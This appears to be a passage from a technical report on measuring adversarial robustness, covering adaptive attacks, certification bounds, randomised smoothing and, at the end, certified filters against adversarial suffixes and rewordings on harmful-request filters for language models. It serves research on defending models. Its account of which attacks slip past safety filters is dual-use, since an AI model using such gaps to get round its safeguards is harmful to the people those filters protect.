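Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial inputs. Seven of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference relied on gradients that were hard for an attacker to use, and researchers circumvented all seven. In a later study, researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Most of these successes came from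 adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence.

AutoAttack is not adaptive in this sense, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under it. No interval around the earlier figures could have shown this.

Even an adaptive attack can be unsuited to the model it tests. Randomised ensembles, which pick one of several models at random for each input, had appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 15 points over a single model. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack behind that result can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists. Under an attack better suited to random choice, the ensembles were less robust than the single model. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the sampling margin on each rate would be about one point,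 so the original gain would have looked highly significant.

The same thing has happened recently in the neighbouring field of protecting training data from attackers who try to reconstruct it from a model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that, against most defences, attacks with simple adaptive changes recover substantially more than the fixed attacks researchers had been using.

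Sometimes the gap comes from the software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarise a benchmark that ran 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each attack by how closely it matched the best result from all of them. On CIFAR-10, one version of the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in another software library scored 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Two evaluators could therefore report equally narrow intervals for the same named attack while measuring very different suite risks. The score is relative to the other attacks, so it cannot detect a failure that all 102 missed.

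To reduce computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and runs fewer steps. Its reported robust accuracies are about half a percentage point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. With 10,000 images and a risk near one half, that difference is about one standard error, so a nominal 95% interval from the shortened suite would contain the full suite's risk only about 83% of the time. The paper evaluates all its models the same way, which makes its comparisons between them fairer than its absolute figures.

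Scionis and colleagues ran the most systematic recent re-evaluation, testing 30 published defences on 1,000 images each. They chose their attacks and query budgets using 17 of the defences and held out the other 13, which reduces the chance that their attack ensembles worked only on the models used to choose them. The table compares the risk measured with AutoAttack and with their largest ensemble for some of the held-out defences. It uses the paper's labels, where C stands for CIFAR-10 and I for ImageNet.

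| Defence | Limit on | Risk by AutoAttack | Risk by new ensemble | Change in points | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | Euclidean length | 79.7% | 84.5% | +4.8 | ±2.5 |
| I9 | Euclidean length | 68.4% | 72.6% | +4.2 | ±2.9 |
| C6 | Euclidean length | 35.8% | 37.3% | +1.5 | ±3.0 |
| I3 | Total change | 65.5% | 68.0% | +2.5 | ±2.9 |
| C4 | Largest change to a pixel | 32.2% | 32.1% | −0.1 | ±2.9 |
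| I6 | Largest change to a pixel | 67.8% | 66.9% | −0.9 | ±2.9 |

Over the 13 held-out defences, the new ensemble's risk was higher than AutoAttack's by an average of 1.5 points for limits on Euclidean length and 0.6 points for limits on total change. It was 0.2 points lower for limits on the largest change to a pixel. Most of the differences are smaller than the sampling margin with 1,000 images, so an interval around AutoAttack's figure would often have contained the new one, though not for I3. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the margin for I3 would be about 0.4 points, so a figure 1.5 points away would also fall well outside the interval.

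The sampling margin in the table is for AutoAttack's rate. The change in rate between the two suites has a smaller margin because both attacked the same images. If the new ensemble broke every image that AutoAttack broke, the change for I3 is 4.8 ± 1.3 points.

The largest changes occurred when the defence faced a type of perturbation it had not been trained to resist. I3 and I9 were both trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Four of the 30 defences are CIFAR-10 models trained only against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and the two suites agree to within 0.1 points for all four on that type of perturbation. This suggests that AutoAttack's leaderboard figures are more accurate for the threat each model was built to resist than for other threats.

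However, agreement between suites is weaker evidence than agreement with a verifier. All the attacks in the new ensemble and most of those in AutoAttack use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the new ensemble does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. The negative changes in the table also show that the suite that is stronger overall can miss failures that the other finds.

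Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing defences. The evaluator runs a small number of queries on a new defence and rejects it if it does worse than an established defence did under the full ensemble. In their example, C9 has a risk of 64.0% after 4,000 queries, and C6 has a risk of 33.3% after 12,000. More queries on C9 can only raise its measured risk, so they are right that the measured order cannot reverse in C9's favour. But C6's true risk may also exceed its measured risk by an unknown amount, and the true order would be different if that gap were more than 30 points larger than C9's remaining one. That is unlikely for a well-studied model, but many defences are only a point or two apart. Proving that one defence is more robust than another requires a lower bound on the weaker one's risk and an upper bound on the stronger one's, and attacks provide only the lower bound.

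## Bounding risk from both sides with attacks and certificates

Certificates can supply an upper bound on risk, which attacks cannot. The evaluator attacks every input in the sample, counts those the attack breaks as failures, and runs a certification method on the rest. Inputs with a certificate count as safe, and the others are unresolved.

### The three-way count

Suppose that a verifier proves 400 of the 520 survivors in the invented data safe. That leaves 480 broken inputs, 400 certified and 120 unresolved. An ideal attacker could break 48% of the sample if all the unresolved inputs are safe, and 60% if none of them is. In the population,

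$$\Pr(\text{broken})\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ 1-\Pr(\text{certified}).$$

Each end of the range is a mean of zeros and ones, so the bootstrap works for both, as long as each redrawn row keeps its certificate along with its attack results. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound can compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the uncertified share. If 600 of 1,000 inputs are uncertified, adversarial risk is at most 62.6%, with 95% confidence. Without certificates, the upper bound would be 100%.

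The evaluator may give difficult inputs more computing time, or try a second verifier on them, without invalidating this bound. A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe input, so the number of certified inputs cannot exceed the number of safe inputs. Developers must still finalize the model before they see the test inputs.

### The Imbens–Manski interval

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, studied an average when some of the data are missing and could take any value within known limits. Unresolved inputs are missing data of this kind, since each could be a 0 or a 1.

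Their main idea is that the true value can be close to at most one end of a wide range. If the true risk is 60%, the interval will miss it only when the upper end comes out too low. The lower end would have to be wrong by more than seven standard errors to matter. The evaluator can therefore allow a 5% error at each end instead of 2.5%. Write $\hat L$ and $\hat U$ for the two estimated ends and $s_L$ and $s_U$ for their standard errors. The interval runs from $\hat L-C s_L$ to $\hat U+C s_U$, where $C$ solves

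$$\Phi\Big(C+\frac{\hat U-\hat L}{\max(s_L,s_U)}\Big)-\Phi(-C)=0.95.$$

In the invented data, $C$ is 1.645, and the interval runs from 45.4% to 62.5%. Taking the outer ends of two separate two-sided 95% intervals would give 44.9% to 63.0%.

The Imbens–Manski interval is the narrower of the two whenever any inputs are unresolved. When none are, $C$ is 1.96 and the intervals are the same. $C$ falls to 1.77 when the unresolved share is half a standard error, to 1.68 at one standard error, and to nearly 1.645 at two. With 1,000 inputs and a risk near one half, one standard error is about 16 unresolved inputs. Always using 1.645 would reduce coverage to 90% when every input is resolved. Switching to 1.96 in that case alone would make the interval wider with no unresolved inputs than with a few.

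The wider interval is still useful because it covers the whole range from 48% to 60%, while the Imbens–Manski interval covers only the true risk. That range would remain even if the evaluator ran the same attacks and verifier on unlimited inputs.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the method relies on a hidden assumption that the estimate of the gap between the two ends becomes unusually precise as the gap shrinks. The three-way count satisfies this assumption because a population without unresolved inputs never produces any in a sample. The assumption can fail if the evaluator attacks one sample and certifies another, because the two ends then vary separately and can even cross. The true gap cannot be negative, but its estimate is then noisy, which Stoye identifies as Andrews's counterexample to the bootstrap. Stoye proposes a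 different interval for that case.

### What a verifier proves

For a classifier, a verifier searches for the allowed input at which the correct label's lead over the other labels is smallest. If that lead is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the label. An exact verifier can decide every case, given enough time. A conservative verifier computes a lower bound on this smallest lead and does not certify the input if the bound is not positive, even though the input may be safe.

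Interval arithmetic shows where the slack comes from. Suppose two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes the first minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. Both results lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and their sum is always zero. But a method that tracks only the range of each unit allows the sum to be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. This slack builds up from layer to layer.

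Another conservative method uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the lead can shrink per unit of change in the input. It certifies an input if the lead exceeds $L$ times the allowed change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports results for one CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.141. These results imply that attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4% of the test images, the method certified 46.1%, and 20.5% were unresolved. With 10,000 images, the Imbens–Manski interval runs from 32.6% to 54.7%. Sampling error adds less than one point at each end, so a better attack or verifier would narrow the interval far more than additional images would.

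That count includes only changed predictions as failures, whereas adversarial risk also includes predictions that were wrong before any attack. About 36% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, so the upper bound on adversarial risk is about 64%, before accounting for sampling error.

Murray also shows that a certificate can be false for the network as it runs on a computer, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In one experiment, Murray magnified an MNIST network's rounding errors by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and a formally verified certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, a search found an allowed image that the running network classified differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates. It refuted none on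 the ordinary networks at the standard limits, so rounding is mainly a concern when the evaluator does not trust whoever supplied the weights. Accounting for rounding can also leave more images unresolved. On the unaltered CIFAR-10 network, Murray's basic method certifies 27.2 points fewer images, which raises the unresolved share to 47.7%.

### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers must analyse a network's internal structure. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input and returns the label that the original network, called the base classifier, gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input as follows.

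1. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to 100 copies of the input, run the base classifier on them, and note the most common label.
2. Run the base classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that label.
3. Compute a one-sided 99.9% Clopper–Pearson lower bound, $\underline p$, on the label's probability under noise.
4. If $\underline p$ is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise, certify the label for all perturbations of Euclidean length less than
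$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p).$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the label appears in 90,000 of the 100,000 copies. Then the lower bound is 89.7% and the certified radius is 0.63. The input counts as safe against perturbations of length 0.5 if the label is also correct. If the label appeared in 900 of 1,000 copies instead, the radius would be only 0.56.

The formula comes from the worst-case base classifier. A perturbation of length $d$ shifts every noisy copy of the input by $d$. Among all base classifiers that return the label with probability $\underline p$ before the shift, the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation has the largest drop in the label's probability. That probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. The proof assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so the method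 works for networks of any size.

The number of copies limits the radius, which is only about $3.8\sigma$ even if all 100,000 agree. Certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way also takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). That paper trains a second network to predict the label probabilities and then calibrates its radii. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid under repeated checking, so that sampling can stop once an input's status is clear.

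### Allowing for false certificates

Smoothing can certify an unsafe input by bad luck. In the procedure above, the chance of this is at most $\alpha=0.001$ for each unsafe input. If $c$ is the probability that a random input receives a certificate, then $c\le(1-R_{\text{adv}})+\alpha R_{\text{adv}}$, and so

$$R_{\text{adv}}\le\frac{1-c}{1-\alpha}.$$

The evaluator therefore divides the upper bound on the uncertified share by 0.999. If the 400 certificates in the invented data had come from smoothing, the bound of 62.6% would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. With smoothing, retrying failed inputs with new noise weakens the guarantee, since ten tries could raise $\alpha$ from 0.1% to 1%.

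The form of the correction matters more when $\alpha$ is larger. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) used 95% confidence limits and multiplied the certified accuracy by 95%. If 40% of inputs receive certificates, that gives 38%, but the inequality guarantees only 36.8%. The guarantee is lower because the 5% limits an unsafe input's chance of getting a certificate. If most inputs are unsafe, more than 5% of the certificates can be false.

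Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fraction of test inputs that are safe. If 400 of 1,000 inputs are certified, then with 95% confidence at least 39.6% of those 1,000 inputs are safe, slightly below the certified 40%. They found this correction negligible in their own experiments and left it out of their main results.

### Attacking and certifying the same model

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the attacks have to target that classifier too. If an evaluator attacked the base classifier instead, the results could show 90% of inputs broken and 40% certified, which add up to 130%. Since the smoothed classifier's label is an estimate, the evaluator should test each final perturbation with fresh noise and count the input as broken only if the label is clearly wrong.

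The deployed system may also differ from the certified one because, in use, a smoothed classifier votes over far fewer noisy copies of an input than it does for certification, and abstains if the vote is close. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of ordinary test images. They warn that an attacker can force abstentions with perturbations inside the certified radius, by making two labels nearly tie. If an abstention counts as a failure, the certificates do not bound the deployed system's risk.

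The attack and the certificates must also assume the same limits on the attacker. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a noise-based CIFAR-10 model kept 50.5% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 43.4%. The attack could make changes of length 0.5, while the certificates cover only 0.10, so the two figures bound different risks and the 7-point difference doesn't measure the unresolved share.

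### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2026

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report both figures for the same networks under the same limits. They trained the networks to be easy to verify, attacked them with AutoAttack, and certified them with α,β-CROWN. In the table, the limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and the intervals assume 10,000 test images.

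| Images and limit | Broken | Not certified | Unresolved, in points | 95% Imbens–Manski interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.45% | 1.47% | 0.02 | 1.2% to 1.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 5.36% | 6.02% | 0.66 | 5.0% to 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 31.61% | 34.92% | 3.31 | 30.8% to 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.31% | 64.16% | 0.85 | 62.5% to 65.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 68.86% | 71.81% | 2.95 | 68.1% to 72.6% |

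These bounds on adversarial risk are tight, but the risks are high. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the paper's comparison is 40.4%, for a specialised architecture called SortNet, while the top model on RobustBench keeps 73.7% under attack. We cannot tell from these figures how much of that difference is robustness that verifiers cannot yet prove.

Each network learned partly from an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack breaks the teacher on 58.0% of images, compared with 63.3% for the certifiable network, and the teacher is 20 points more accurate on ordinary images. But α,β-CROWN could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues list the teacher's certified accuracy as about zero, though 0 out of 10 is compatible with anything up to 26%. The teacher may well be more robust,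 but its developer could not offer a useful upper bound on its risk.

Attacks and certificates can also rank models differently. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the risk was between 30.0% and 40.2% for the training method CC-DIST, and between 31.6% and 34.8% for the paper's own method. CC-DIST looks better under attack but worse by certificates. Because its range contains the other method's range, we can't tell which method has the lower true risk, even before accounting for sampling error.

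### Estimating a robustness margin

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that fail at a fixed perturbation size. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the share of inputs and measures the perturbation size. For each correctly classified input, the critical epsilon is the largest perturbation size at which the label cannot change. The robustness margin at 5% is the 5th percentile of these values. If it is 0.03, an attacker limited to perturbations of that size can change the label on about 5% of the inputs that the model normally gets right. Adversarial risk also counts inputs the model gets wrong without an attack, so a model with a 10% error rate would have an adversarial risk of about 14.5% at that limit.

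Their first estimator sorts the critical epsilons and uses binomial probabilities to choose two of them as the ends of the interval. With 200 inputs, the 95% interval runs from the 5th to the 17th smallest value. The estimator needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The interval is unreliable with too few inputs. With 20, there is a 36% chance that every critical epsilon in the sample lies above the true margin. When that happens, the interval misses the margin, because the formula uses the smallest value as the lower end. As a result, the nominal 95% interval covers the margin only about 63% of the time. Kielhöfer and colleagues consider the estimator unreliable below 20 inputs because of its high variance. The threshold should be higher, since the lower end cannot have an error rate as low as 2.5% with fewer than 72 inputs.

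The second estimator assumes that the critical epsilons follow a log-normal distribution. In tests on three MNIST networks, it needed about 100 inputs to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the first estimator needed at least 200. This advantage depends on the log-normal curve being accurate in the lower tail, where a 5% margin lies, and three small networks are limited evidence that it is.

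Both estimators require the critical epsilons, which are slow to compute exactly, but certificates can bound them from below and attacks can bound them from above. The evaluator can take the lower end of the sorted-value interval from the certified radii and the upper end from the smallest harmful perturbations that attacks find. For 200 inputs, the 5th smallest certified radius is at most the 5th smallest critical epsilon, and the 17th smallest attack distance is at least the 17th smallest critical epsilon. The resulting interval contains the exact one, so it covers the margin at least as often.

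### Why language models rarely have certificates

A verifier needs a precise description of everything the attacker may do. A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to specify, but "all rewordings that keep the meaning" is not. Even a simple list of allowed substitutions soon produces too many versions to check. If an attacker may replace each of ten words with any of ten synonyms, a request has about 26 billion versions. Failure also depends on how a judge rates a long and often random answer, so a proof would have to cover both the judge and every step of the model's writing. Model size alone is less of an obstacle than it was. Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification has reached models with billions of parameters.

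Smoothing needs no access to a model's internals, but the Gaussian version adds noise to numbers, so a version for text would need a different kind of noise and its own proof. At 100,000 noisy copies per request, certifying the 520 requests in AdvBench would take 52 million runs. Testing a model on random rewordings takes less compute, but it bounds only the average failure rate over rewordings, and an attacker needs just one rewording that works.

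The exceptions certify a simpler component against a narrower attack. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects a filter that blocks harmful requests. One variant defends against an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a request. The filter checks the full text and every version with up to $d$ tokens removed from the end, and blocks the request if it flags any of them. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that, no suffix of up to $d$ tokens can get the request through.

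Suppose such a filter flags 950 of 1,000 harmful requests in their original form. Each of those 950 has a certificate, so with 95% confidence the risk from short suffixes is at most 6.3%, regardless of the size of the language model behind the filter. But the filter raises more false alarms because it checks several versions of every request. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it checks 21 versions, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless versions independently, it would block 19% of harmless requests. The certificate also doesn't cover reworded requests, so the upper bound on the risk from rewording remains 100%.
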